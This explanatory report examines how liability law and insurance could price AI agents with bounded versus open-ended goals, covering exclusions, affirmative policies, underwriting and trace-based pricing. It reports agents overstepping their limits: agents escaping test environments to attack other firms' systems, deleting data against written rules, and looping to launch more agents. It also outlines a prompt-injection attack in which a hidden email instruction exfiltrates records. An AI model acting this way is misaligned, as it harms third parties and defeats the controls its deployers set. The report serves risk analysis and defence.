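Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s, when companies hesitated to build plants that might cause more damage than they could pay for. In response, the US passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped operators' liability and arranged funding for claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes three layers of funding: about $500 million from ordinary insurers, about $13 billion from the nuclear industry collectively, and the government above that.

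Trout would adapt this to AI. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences" (events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses). Nobody else would be liable for them. The law would cap each developer's liability and require developers to carry insurance. Insurers would almost certainly have to pool their capacity to offer enough cover.

Trout points out that insolvency already limits what developers pay. A developer will bear more of the expected harm under a liability cap than under unlimited liability if the cap is well above its own resources and it has to insure. Trout also expects that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would mostly reduce activity and do little to increase care.

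The size of the cap is therefore crucial. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) says that US law caps nuclear liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The two private layers come to about $13.5 billion, roughly a tenth of Anthropic's cash. A cap of that size would protect Anthropic from liabilities it could easily pay, which would weaken its incentive to be careful.

Exclusive liability is a bigger problem for the choice between bounded and open-ended agents. Nuclear law concentrates liability on the company that runs the plant, but Trout would concentrate it on the company that made the model. A deployer whose open-ended instruction set off a catastrophe would owe nothing. This hardly matters for a supplier with 25,000, which would have ignored nearly all of the risk anyway. But a bank or an electricity company with billions to lose has a reason to choose its agents' goals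 carefully, and exclusive developer liability would remove it. Trout favors the rule because developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than operators can, and because having one defendant reduces litigation and keeps premiums down. One compromise would let developers recover some of the cost from reckless deployers, though that would bring back some of the litigation.

The comparison with nuclear power also has limits. *Catastrophic Liability* acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem less clear than those of nuclear accidents. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over which events count as an "AI incident" for insurance purposes. Under Trout's scheme these disputes could be fierce, because the definition would determine who was liable and whether the cap applied.

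### The state as the last insurer

Above the cap, either the government pays or victims go uncompensated. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* concludes from nuclear accidents that only governments can reliably ensure full compensation once claims exceed what private parties can pay. The usual objection to government payment is that taxpayers would bear the worst losses while shareholders kept the profits.

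Trout replies that governments already carry this risk. They can't credibly promise to refuse help after a disaster, so they may as well charge for that help beforehand. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that a government could also demand better security and more transparency in return. It adds that the nuclear scheme has earned the US government a modest net income.

How the government calculates its charge determines how firms respond. Under the nuclear scheme, the US government set each plant's fee by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed amount. Trout observes that an operator could lower this fee only by designing a smaller plant, so the fee gave operators no reason to run their plants more safely.

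For AI, Trout proposes a compulsory fee for each training run above a certain amount of computing power. The fee would be based on a regular survey of experts about the chance of various disasters. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays people more for answers that are more common than respondents predicted. In theory, honest answers then earn the most, provided that people expect most others to be honest. Developers would take part but have an obvious reason to understate the danger, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Some of the money would go to safety research. Trout says the survey method needs more testing.

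A government can charge in advance for the risk of human extinction, even though no government or insurer could pay anyone afterward. But a developer would pay this fee when it trained the model, before any deployer had given the model a goal. The supplier's share of the cost would be the same whether its agent sent three reminders or pursued every customer indefinitely, much as the nuclear fee was the same for a carefully run plant and a careless one. To influence the supplier's choice, the government would also have to charge for deployment and ask the experts how much risk an open-ended goal adds.

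## What insurers ask, cover and exclude

Insurance, whether compulsory or voluntary, would push a poor supplier towards the bounded agent only if the insurer could tell which agent it was covering. An insurer could distinguish the two agents through the questions it asks before selling a policy, the losses it covers or the losses it excludes. As of December 2026, few insurers seem to make any of these depend on the agent's goal.

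### Silent cover and why insurers are ending it

Suppose the supplier has a commercial general liability policy, the standard US policy for injury and damage that a business causes to other people, and it doesn't mention AI. If the supplier's agent switches off the refrigerator and the caterer claims for the spoiled food, the insurer probably has to pay, because nothing in the policy excludes the loss. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may be in policies not designed for agents (cited in Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*).

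Silent cover leaves insurers paying for losses they never priced. They also learn little from the claims they pay, because they can't see which policyholders use agents or which claims involve one. CSIS, a Washington think tank, regards this lack of information as the most basic obstacle to insuring AI. Its paper *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) says insurers don't know which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the safety controls they describe exist.

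Insurers also worry that one fault could produce many claims at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes a whole run of defective goods before anybody notices. Agents carry a similar risk because many firms build them on the same few models. Three developers supply over 80% of the business market for such models, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

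About twenty years ago, insurers found that ordinary policies were paying for data breaches, so they excluded those losses and began selling separate cyber policies. Lyons thinks insurance for AI is following the same course, only faster.

Silent cover does not favour the bounded agent. If the supplier pays the same premium for either agent and the insurer pays every claim, the open-ended agent is worth 30 more per task, the same as with no liability.

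### The Insurance Services Office exclusions

The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most US general liability insurers start from. In July 2025 it published optional generative AI exclusions that insurers can attach to policies from January 2026.

A general liability policy has two main parts. Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Form CG 40 47 excludes losses arising out of generative AI from both parts, while CG 40 48 excludes them only from Coverage B. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, by the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", explains that a third form, CG 35 08, applies to separate policies for products and completed work.

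Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 40 48, defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses such as text, images or code. An agent built on a language model fits this definition. It acts by generating text or code that other software carries out, so an insurer could argue that the harm from switching off a refrigerator arises out of generative AI, just as the harm from sending a false email does.

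For three losses that the supplier's agent might cause, the likely results are:

| Loss | Does the standard policy pay? | With CG 40 48? | With CG 40 47? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caterer's food spoils | Probably | Probably | No |
| A false credit report defames the builder | Probably | No | No |
| An agent defrauds a stranger of savings | Probably not | No | No |

The answers are the same for bounded and open-ended agents because the definition depends on what a system can produce, not on its goal. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* criticises the definition for combining systems that return an answer and wait with agents that plan and act over long periods. But separating agents from chatbots would still leave the reminder agent and the cash-recovery agent in the same category. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that some insurers have written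 their own definitions that name autonomous agents. These definitions also don't distinguish bounded agents from open-ended ones.

The phrase "arising out of" also makes the exclusion broad. The insurance broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 may apply even if AI was only one contributing factor. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), Matt Levin, head of research at the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage, describes a contractor who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to an accident, he says, the contractor may have no cover.

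The forms make no exception for work that a person has checked. If a credit controller approves an agent's false letter, the insurer can still invoke the exclusion because the agent helped write it. Narrowing the agent's permissions doesn't restore cover either, so these exclusions give deployers no incentive to adopt any of the three limits they can put on an agent.

### Broader exclusions

W. R. Berkley, a large US insurer, has gone further. Its form excludes "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone, according to Big "I". The exclusion covers all AI, including generative AI. Berkley might refuse a claim even if the supplier used no AI itself but relied on a credit report compiled by somebody else's software.

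The law firm Haynes Boone quotes another policy that excludes claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI. The firm notes that policyholders can negotiate such clauses. A large company with a good broker is more likely to succeed than a small supplier.

Wording like Berkley's appears mainly in policies covering directors and officers or employment claims. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes "absolute" exclusions spreading through these policies, while cyber insurance remains the most stable source of cover for AI. Each kind of policy is narrowing separately, so a loss can end up covered by none of them. Fenwick adds that an insurer may withdraw cover by changing a definition or an application form, without any clause that a policyholder would recognise as an AI exclusion.

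John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers benefit when policies are easy to sell, but the contractor's single estimate supports his point.

### How widely regulators have approved them

In the United States, insurers generally file new policy wording with each state. The news site The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI losses from corporate policies. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

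Insuraviews, which tracks filings, found a lower approval rate for January to 21 April, according to Big "I". Regulators had approved just over 41% of filings and rejected fewer than 1%. The gap probably reflects filings that were still pending and differences in what each source counted. Both sources suggest that regulators rarely reject filings. When they do, their reasons include overly broad wording, missing definitions, conflicts with state AI laws and clauses that remove the insurer's duty to defend the policyholder in court.

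Trades Coverage counted 4,078 generative AI exclusion filings across 49 states and the District of Columbia by the end of July, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed the standard forms or their own by April.

The count doesn't fully support that headline, because it measures filings, not policies. One insurer filing one form in 40 states produces 40 records, and an insurer may get approval for a form and then keep it in reserve. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG told Illinois regulators that claims from generative AI were likely to increase, which is a reason to want an exclusion available before using it. Big "I" expects underwriters to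 apply the exclusions case by case. Nobody has published a count of how many businesses have lost cover.

### What an exclusion does to the supplier's choice

If the insurer excludes AI losses, the supplier has to pay for them itself. A supplier that is liable for all the harm and has enough money to pay for it then chooses the bounded agent, as in the original example. A blanket exclusion can therefore give suppliers a stronger incentive to deploy bounded agents than silent cover does, even though the insurer never asked about the agent's goal.

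The result reverses if the supplier has only 25,000 in assets, since it can't pay for most of the open-ended agent's large loss. The people harmed also lose the insurance that would have paid them. Small firms are least able to negotiate an exclusion away.

An exclusion also gives businesses a reason to avoid generative AI altogether, since the same policy would still cover a human credit controller's mistakes. CSIS fears that businesses will treat an activity they can't insure as if it were illegal. That would discourage them from using the reminder agent as well as the cash-recovery agent.

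Insuraviews expects some insurers to keep blanket exclusions and others to restore cover for AI that the policyholder has disclosed and can audit. To qualify, the supplier might have to show its insurer the agent's instructions and traces, which would at least let someone outside the firm see the agent's goal.

### Policies that expressly cover AI

Affirmative cover is insurance that explicitly covers AI losses. Some insurers add it to an existing policy, often with a lower limit for those losses, and others sell it as a separate policy.

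| Seller | What it covers | Condition or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| CFC | AI losses under seven existing kinds of policy, since June 2026 | Depends on the policy that the wording extends |
| Munich Re | The performance of particular AI systems, including a mortgage-screening tool | Munich Re evaluated the mortgage tool itself |
| Testudo | Third-party claims over AI errors, infringement, injury, property damage and data leaks | Planned to exclude firms that sell AI or adapt models into products |
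| Cowbell | A small firm's own losses from AI agents, and claims by others | Underwriters consider observability, autonomy and governance |

Armilla and AXA XL sell cover for specific AI risks, such as false output or a model that performs worse than promised. Harbor, a San Francisco startup that raised $10 million in October, wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business's *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

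According to CSIS, the largest limits are about $25–50 million per policyholder. That is ample for the supplier, whose worst loss is 100,000. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that the biggest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much, and describes current policies as expensive and often narrow. In August, Trades Coverage found no admitted insurer offering a replacement for the excluded cover. Admitted insurers hold a state licence, and a state fund usually protects their customers if the insurer fails. Businesses face a larger gap now than when insurers began excluding hacking from general policies, because cyber insurance was already on sale then.

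The sellers differ in how closely they examine a customer's AI. Munich Re can measure how often a mortgage tool is wrong because the tool does one job with a checkable answer. Testudo promised not to burden customers with long audits. That should help small firms buy cover, but it gives Testudo little chance to discover that an agent's instruction has no stopping point.

### Cowbell and the agent that exceeds its scope

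Cowbell launched its policy for small and medium-sized US businesses on 10 November 2026. It sells the policy through wholesale brokers on a non-admitted basis. According to Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, the policy responds to an "AI Incident", which includes an AI tool:

- exceeding its authorised scope
- acting without required approval
- exposing data without authorisation
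- producing inaccurate or unsafe output
- failing to operate within established controls

Manipulation by an outsider, unstable behaviour and algorithmic discrimination also count.

An agent can exceed its scope only if the deployer has set one. A supplier that authorises three reminders has a simple claim if the agent sends forty. But if the supplier told the agent to recover as much cash as possible, Cowbell could argue that the supplier had authorised the fortieth reminder, and perhaps even switching off the refrigerator. Clear written limits therefore make a deployer's cover more dependable, which is a modest incentive to bound the agent.

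The size of that reward depends on what else the policy covers. If Cowbell charged the same premium for both agents and paid for all the harm the bounded agent caused, the supplier would switch to the bounded agent only if the policy left the supplier to pay for more than three-quarters of the harm the open-ended agent caused. The policy seems unlikely to leave that much uncovered, because a claim that fails under "authorised scope" may succeed under "unsafe output" or "unstable behaviour".

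The trigger also rewards writing a limit more than enforcing one. A supplier could tell its agent never to touch refrigerators, give it the controls anyway, and expect Cowbell to pay when it disobeyed. A court might apply the same reasoning to the PocketOS deletion, where written rules barred the agent from running destructive commands but its token let it delete data. But an insurer could reply that an agent's scope is whatever its permissions allow, and Bacudo doesn't report how the policy defines scope.

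Cowbell's example claims all involve a missing or weak control. A payments agent releases money for cancelled orders without human sign-off. A bookkeeping agent files returns using outdated tax rates, without human review. A quoting agent gets stuck in a loop and keeps launching more agents, and weak spending controls let the bill grow until the business suspends the agent.

For the quoting agent, Cowbell's policy covers "runaway usage costs" from looping or escalating tasks. These costs are one of the few losses that give every deployer a reason to limit an agent's effort, because deployers normally bear them without anyone having to sue. Insuring these costs weakens that reason unless Cowbell first requires a spending limit.

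Cowbell's underwriters look at how a business monitors its AI tools, what authority the tools have and what controls govern them, and they may well insist on limits. They can collect some of this information through connections to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. These factors mostly concern permissions and supervision. A strict underwriter could use them to make the policy safe to offer, but under its trigger alone, the policy mainly pays when an AI tool exceeds its authority.

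### Cyber policies after agents left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had left controlled test environments and attacked other companies' systems without direct human instruction. In one incident, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The incidents caused no reported damage, but they highlighted the risks such agents pose to companies and insurers. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that in late August, cyber insurers including Beazley, QBE and MSIG were reviewing and rewording their policies as AI systems took on more autonomous tasks.

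Traditional cyber policies are written for security events, such as a stranger breaking in or an employee stealing data. A company in Hugging Face's position can describe the incident as a break-in, though its insurer may have to decide whether an AI system counts as an attacker under the policy. The harder case is a company damaged by its own agent. Claims Journal describes a hypothetical agent that has permission to fix security flaws but instead exploits one, moves through the network and exposes sensitive data. There is no outside attacker, and the agent may have had authorised access from the start.

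Most cyber insurers are clarifying that their policies still apply when AI is involved, and are adding few exclusions. QBE treats AI as amplifying existing cyber risks, and says its policies still cover conventional cyber incidents caused by AI. Beazley says that customers want broad policies to include AI, and that it is developing new cover.

Some in the industry are discussing narrower exclusions. One would apply when a single model causes losses at many companies at once. Another would specify that a costly decision by an agent "acting as designed" is not a cyber event.

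The second idea could matter a lot to the supplier. An open-ended agent that does something drastic to recover cash is arguably acting as designed, so the supplier would bear the loss. If a bounded agent ignores its limit, it is not acting as designed, and the insurer might pay. Of the wording under discussion, this comes closest to charging a deployer for giving an agent a broad goal. The match is imperfect because a bounded agent can also cause a loss while doing exactly what its deployer intended, for example by sending a second reminder to the wrong person.

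The wording wouldn't have singled out the Hugging Face incident as an open-ended case either, because the models' test had a definite end.

### What underwriters ask

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists questions an insurer should ask a business that uses agents. The right-hand column below sorts them by the kind of limit they concern.

| Question about the system | What the answer mainly reveals |
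|---|---|
| Does it deal with customers or only with staff? | Who could be harmed |
| Does it recommend actions or carry them out? | Permissions |
| How much human oversight is there? | Supervision |
| Is it one agent or several working together? | How a fault could spread |
| Does it use text, code, images, voice or tools? | Partly permissions |
| How open-ended is the use case? | The range of tasks, and perhaps the goal |
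| How much does it transform its inputs? | The complexity of the work |

Only the question about the use case comes close to covering the agent's goal, and a deployer could answer it honestly without mentioning that the agent has no stopping point. The cash-recovery agent has one narrow use, chasing invoices, so the supplier might say that its use case isn't open-ended. A general office assistant has a very open-ended use case, although each job it does may have a clear end. To learn about the goal, an insurer would do better to ask what the agent does when it can't succeed and what makes it stop.

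Insurers should also ask who in the organisation is responsible for AI risk, what powers those people have and how well they understand the system. They should review access settings, limits on how fast the agent can act, test results, incident records, plans for undoing changes, and how often people override the agent. Limiting the number or speed of actions can make an agent safer, but an open-ended agent that is only slowed down still has a reason to continue.

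Actual practice appears less thorough. In Andrews's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, insurance educator Panos Leledakis said that insurers were starting to consider AI policies, access controls, staff training, human review and logging, but described this as "directional rather than formalized". CSIS reports that Beazley's underwriters now ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. In surveys cited by *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

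### The rule of two

The report suggests testing whether a customer's staff can explain the "rule of two", a guideline for limiting an agent's permissions. An agent should be able to do at most two of three things:

1. process input from untrusted sources
2. access private data
3. communicate with outsiders or make significant internal changes

An attacker might hide an instruction in an email telling the agent to send confidential records to an outside address. The attack works only if the agent can read the email, access the records and send data outside, so removing any one of these abilities prevents it.

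The supplier's bounded agent could fail this test. If it reads customers' replies, looks up their invoices and sends reminders, it has all three abilities. The open-ended agent could pass if it read the same replies and invoices but could only save drafts for a credit controller. The supplier could make either agent comply by sending replies to a person instead of the agent, but the open-ended agent could still send reminders indefinitely. The rule helps protect against hijacking, but an insurer can't use it to find out whether an agent has a stopping point.

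### Tests and certificates

An insurer can't rely only on what customers write in a questionnaire. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that customers often answer wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, and that an annual form quickly goes out of date. It recommends several kinds of test. A performance evaluation runs the agent on typical work to find how often it fails. Red teaming tries to make the agent misbehave, ideally over a long exchange, because a model that refuses the first request may comply by the tenth. Chaos testing introduces a fault, such as false data from one agent, to see whether the other agents contain it.

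A tester could detect an open-ended goal by including a customer who never pays and counting the actions the agent then takes. If the test included only invoices that customers eventually pay, agents with bounded and open-ended goals would look much more alike.

Certificates could spare insurers some of this work. The report compares four standards and frameworks:

- ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization, which is unrelated to the Insurance Services Office, certifies an organisation's system for managing AI but gives little technical guidance.
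- The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST, is voluntary and offers no certificate.
- STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, certifies detailed controls that focus on cybersecurity.
- AIUC-1 certifies business agents and requires them to reach set scores in quarterly tests.

Only AIUC-1 sets such scores. It also has specific rules about false output, including filters and citations, whereas ISO 42001 has none. The comparison doesn't cover whether any standard requires an agent's goal to have an endpoint.

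The report's lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains AIUC-1 and, as Rosanes notes, certifies and insures agents. The company would benefit if insurers accepted the report's case for frequent testing and detailed standards. The report discloses this interest. It also describes AIUC-1 as more rigid and burdensome than its rivals, and predicts that US courts will pay more attention to NIST's framework than to ISO 42001.

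Insurers could still come to require stopping points through certification. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with electrical fires, and building codes later came to require certified equipment. If a standard for agents capped effort or spending, an insurer could make certification a condition of cover and dispute a claim if the deployer had removed the cap.

Insurers may eventually get information directly from the companies that host the models. The report proposes sharing records of which tools an agent uses and how often, along with anonymised summaries of whether its work stays within its original field. An insurer could use the summaries to spot an agent that had moved from customer support into financial advice, but would need the tool records to spot one that had emailed the same customer forty times about the same invoice.

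## Whether insurers can price the difference between bounded and open-ended agents

An insurer that knows which agent it is covering still has to decide what to charge. The open-ended agent earns the supplier 30 more per task than the bounded one, so the supplier switches to the bounded agent only if insuring the open-ended one costs over 30 more per task.

### How a premium is built

Most of a premium usually pays for expected claims. If the supplier is liable for all the harm and the policy covers all of it, expected claims are 40 per task for the open-ended agent and 2 for the bounded one. If premiums equal those amounts, the supplier chooses the bounded agent because it keeps 43 per task after the premium, compared with 35 for the open-ended agent.

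The insurer also needs capital beyond the claims it expects, so that it can survive bad years. Investors want a return on that capital, so the insurer adds a charge, called a loading, to the premium. Suppose it holds enough to cover all but the worst year in a hundred, and the capital costs 10% a year. If it insures 2,500 open-ended tasks a year, it expects one loss of 100,000 but must be able to pay for four. The extra 300,000 of capital costs 30,000 a year, or 12 per task, which raises the premium to 52. For 2,500 bounded tasks, the loading is only 0.24 per task, because the insurer needs enough to cover only about eleven losses of 1,000 each.

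A larger pool needs a smaller loading per task. With 250,000 open-ended tasks, the insurer expects 100 losses on average and about 124 in a bad year, so the loading falls to roughly 1 per task. This assumes the losses are independent.

The rest of the premium covers profit and the costs of selling policies, handling claims and checking clients. Suppose it costs 5,000 a year to check whether an agent has a stopping point. That adds 0.50 per task for a firm that runs 10,000 bounded tasks, but 50 per task for a firm that runs 100, which is more than the agent earns per task. The insurer will probably skip the check for small clients and charge them all the same rate.

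To charge different premiums for bounded and open-ended agents, an insurer has to tell them apart at a reasonable cost and estimate the losses from each. It also has to notice if a client switches designs after buying the policy, since the supplier can turn one kind of agent into the other by rewriting a sentence in its instructions.

### One premium for both agents

Suppose the insurer can't tell the agents apart, and each kind does half of the tasks it covers. It charges the average, 21, for both. The supplier then gains 54 from the open-ended agent and 24 from the bounded one, the same result as when a developer adds a uniform surcharge to its price.

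Some clients will use a bounded agent whatever the premium, and they are paying 21 for cover that costs the insurer 2. If the cover is worth only 5 to them, counting peace of mind, they cancel. The remaining clients have expected claims of 40, so the insurer has to raise its premium to 40. This is adverse selection, in which a price based on average risk attracts clients who are riskier than average and drives away the rest. The clients who left would have paid up to 5, so the insurer could have sold them cover at a profit for any price between 2 and 5.

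The effect on the supplier depends on whether insurance is compulsory. If it is voluntary and the supplier can pay for any loss, the supplier can run the bounded agent uninsured and expect to gain 43. It prefers the insured open-ended agent only while the premium is below 32, so it returns to the bounded agent once enough careful clients have left to push the premium above that. If insurance is compulsory, the supplier pays 40 whichever agent it runs, and gains 35 from the open-ended agent and 5 from the bounded one. A compulsory scheme with a single price therefore discourages use of the bounded agent more than a voluntary scheme that collapses.

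*Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts a high risk of adverse selection in insuring AI agents, because clients know much more than insurers about their own safeguards. For example, two voice agents that give financial advice may look alike from the outside even if only one has strong output filters and suitable human oversight.

### Test results in place of past claims

The same report offers a schematic pricing formula:

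premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is its chance per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. The next two terms adjust for the agent's design and safeguards, and for the industry where it is used. The accumulation loading covers the possibility that many clients claim at once.

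With neutral specification and sector terms, an accumulation loading of 1.1 and a profit margin of 10%, the formula gives premiums of about 49 per task for the open-ended agent and 2.4 for the bounded one. The supplier would choose the bounded agent. The formula has no separate term for the agent's goal, so an insurer would have to reflect it in the probability or the system specifications.

Insurers normally estimate probability from past claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* doubts that this will work for agents, because the length of task they can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so old claims soon describe obsolete systems. It proposes using performance evaluations to estimate how often an agent fails and red teaming to estimate how bad a failure can get. Nuclear insurers did something comparable. By the 1970s they were rating accident risks with remarkable accuracy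 despite having very little data, which the report attributes partly to their engineers and on-site inspections.

Tests help less with rare losses. If the open-ended agent's premium is 40, the bounded agent's must be below 10 for the supplier to prefer it. The bounded agent's known losses account for 2 of that. That leaves at most 8 for the possibility that the bounded agent also causes the loss of 100,000, which corresponds to a chance of 1 in 12,500 per task. To be 95% confident that the chance is no higher, the insurer would need about 37,500 test runs without such a loss.

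An insurer could learn about an agent more easily by watching what it does when it is blocked. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes software that prices each action an agent proposes by how much riskier it is than a safe substitute, such as saving a draft for a person to approve. The software deducts this price from a fixed reserve. When too little of the reserve is left, the software carries out the substitute or refers the action to a person. In a trial with three models and a real database, this prevented all losses when the reserve was small. But the models differed in how many more actions they proposed after the first refusal, and Chen concludes that the choice of model should affect the price.

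The same test could compare two instructions given to one model. An agent with nothing to gain by continuing should propose little after a refusal, and a few dozen runs might reveal whether the two instructions differ in this way. An insurer would still have to find out how well persistence after a refusal predicts claims.

Insurers could also price the difference by changing how they measure exposure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes using actual AI use, such as the number of calls to the model, instead of revenue or company size. The supplier's bounded agent sends at most 600 messages per task. An open-ended agent that sends forty reminders for each of the 200 invoices sends 8,000, so a premium charged per message would be about thirteen times as high. This premium would reflect the agent's persistence without anyone having to read the instruction, but it would also charge for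 a lot of harmless activity.

The report cites discounts that insurers already give for safety. Cyber insurers take up to 25% off for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. With the open-ended agent's premium at 40 per task, discounts of that size would save the supplier at most 10 or 16 per task for switching to a bounded agent. The supplier needs to save more than 30, which would take a discount of over 75%. However, the existing discounts reward better practice within one kind of risk. An insurer that put bounded and open-ended agents in separate classes could start from a different rate for each.

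### Pricing a customer, a task and a trace

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, set out a much more detailed method. They would insure each episode, meaning one customer, one task and the trace of what the agent did. They reject pricing by model because the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a regulated financial process. Each episode must belong to a defined role, which fixes the category of task, limits the agent's permissions and gives insurers past traces to compare.

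Their software sorts the actions in a trace into types such as reading, writing, messaging, paying and deleting. It scores each action on five properties:

- how hard it is to undo
- how much it affects
- how uncertain the agent was
- when it came in the task
- how clearly the record would show that it caused a loss

An action's irreversibility score multiplies its other scores, so reading a file scores zero whatever its other scores are. The trace's overall score gives 60% weight to the average score of all actions and 40% to the average of the riskiest fifth. Another formula converts the overall score into the probability of a claim. Fixed rules produce all of these numbers, so a client can check them more easily than scores from a language model.

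The expected insured loss is then

*L* = *p* × *v* × (1 − *ρ*) × E[min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)]

Here *p* is the probability of a claim, *v* is a discount for doubt about whether the agent caused the loss, and *ρ* is the share the client agrees to bear. *S* is the size of the loss, *D* is the deductible (the first part of any loss, which the client pays), and *C* is the most the insurer will pay. E is the average over possible loss sizes.

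With a high limit, no deductible, no sharing and no doubt about cause, the premium is 40 for the supplier's open-ended agent and 2 for its bounded one. A limit of 50,000 cuts the open-ended agent's premium to 20 but doesn't change the bounded agent's, so the difference falls from 38 to 18. The supplier has to bear the other half of the large loss itself, but a supplier with few assets will largely ignore it.

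The premium adds a loading for extreme losses:

*P* = (1 + *θ*)E[*L*] + *λ*CVaR₉₅(*L*)

CVaR₉₅ is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The insurer chooses a general margin *θ* and the weight *λ* it gives to extreme losses.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that repairs a program's handling of dates and then updates a live database. Only two of its ten actions change anything. The update overwrites live records without a trial run and raises the estimated chance of a claim from about 6% to 23%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss for the whole episode is $6,453 and the premium is $12,324, of which about $5,500 is the loading for extreme losses. In their figures, an engineer's review costs $80, so the client would be far better off having one check the update first.

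A method like this benefits the supplier because the insurer needn't wait for a loss. The insurer could see from the trace that the cash-recovery agent had switched off a refrigerator, even if the refrigerator was empty. The method is good at detecting drastic actions like this one. But it is poor at detecting that an agent doesn't stop, because the overall score is built from averages and forty similar reminders score about the same as three.

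### What the simulations found

Xu and colleagues simulated 25,000 episodes for four types of customer, from firms whose agents only look things up to firms whose agents handle money. When every customer paid the same price, it differed from the true expected loss by $17,700 on average. Pricing by customer, task and trace reduced the error to $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while some financial customers underpaid by as much as $55,000. When customers could leave, the low-risk ones did, and the price rose towards the cost of covering the financial customers.

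Accurate prices did not reduce the losses themselves. To reduce losses, the researchers used the same scores to interrupt risky actions, and tested this method on 1,000 real traces of coding agents.

| Policy | Average of the worst 5% of losses | Episodes interrupted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accurate pricing only | about $11,000 | none |
| Interrupt every deletion, database or financial action | $5,018 | 25.7% |
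| Follow the advice of a panel of AI reviewers | about $3,100 | 51.3% |
| Interrupt when the expected saving exceeds the cost of review | $3,069 | 18.8% |

The last policy cut extreme losses by 72% and interrupted fewer than one episode in five. Insurers may therefore prevent more disasters by requiring such checks than by refining their premiums.

All these dollar amounts are simulated, including those attached to real traces. There is no public record yet of settled insurance claims for AI agents, so the researchers based the size of losses on 31 public cases, most of which didn't involve AI agents. They also assumed how much of a loss a review would prevent. An expert who checked 300 of the labels accepted 295 unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible. But the expert fully agreed with the reasoning behind the loss in only 53.7% of the 300 cases, and partly agreed in the rest.

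Much of the drop in pricing error also comes from how the simulation works. It first draws the true chance of failure for each episode, then generates the actions from that number with a little noise, so the traces necessarily reveal it. Real traces are much less informative. Given one coding task that failed and one that succeeded, the method rates the failure as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a small trial on customer-service tasks, the relationship between rated risk and failure could even reverse, because some agents failed by doing too little.

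An insurer would also need complete traces. The actuary Li gives the example of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose inbox an OpenClaw agent deleted. It wasn't straightforward to reconstruct what the agent had done or why.

### A defined role can have an endless goal

Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer can learn such prices from data only if a defined role limits what the agent does. Their main theorem gives a number of past episodes that is enough for trace-based pricing to beat a single price. That number grows in proportion to *d*, the number of features that describe a trace, and rises quickly as the differences in expected loss between clients shrink relative to the largest possible loss. A role keeps *d* finite, because *d* is at most the number of features recorded at each step times the maximum number of steps.

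The theorem gives an amount of data that is sufficient for pricing. A cleverer method might need less, so the theorem doesn't prove that pricing is impossible without a role. The researchers accept that one could compress a general-purpose agent's behaviour into a short list of features, but they object that the choice of features would be arbitrary, so neither a client nor a claims adjuster could verify why an agent had received a particular price.

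The researchers exclude from cover agents that explore without a set task, keep improving themselves, or give themselves new goals while in use. These agents have no comparable history, and the researchers think cover should wait for narrower roles, explicit caps or some form of public governance.

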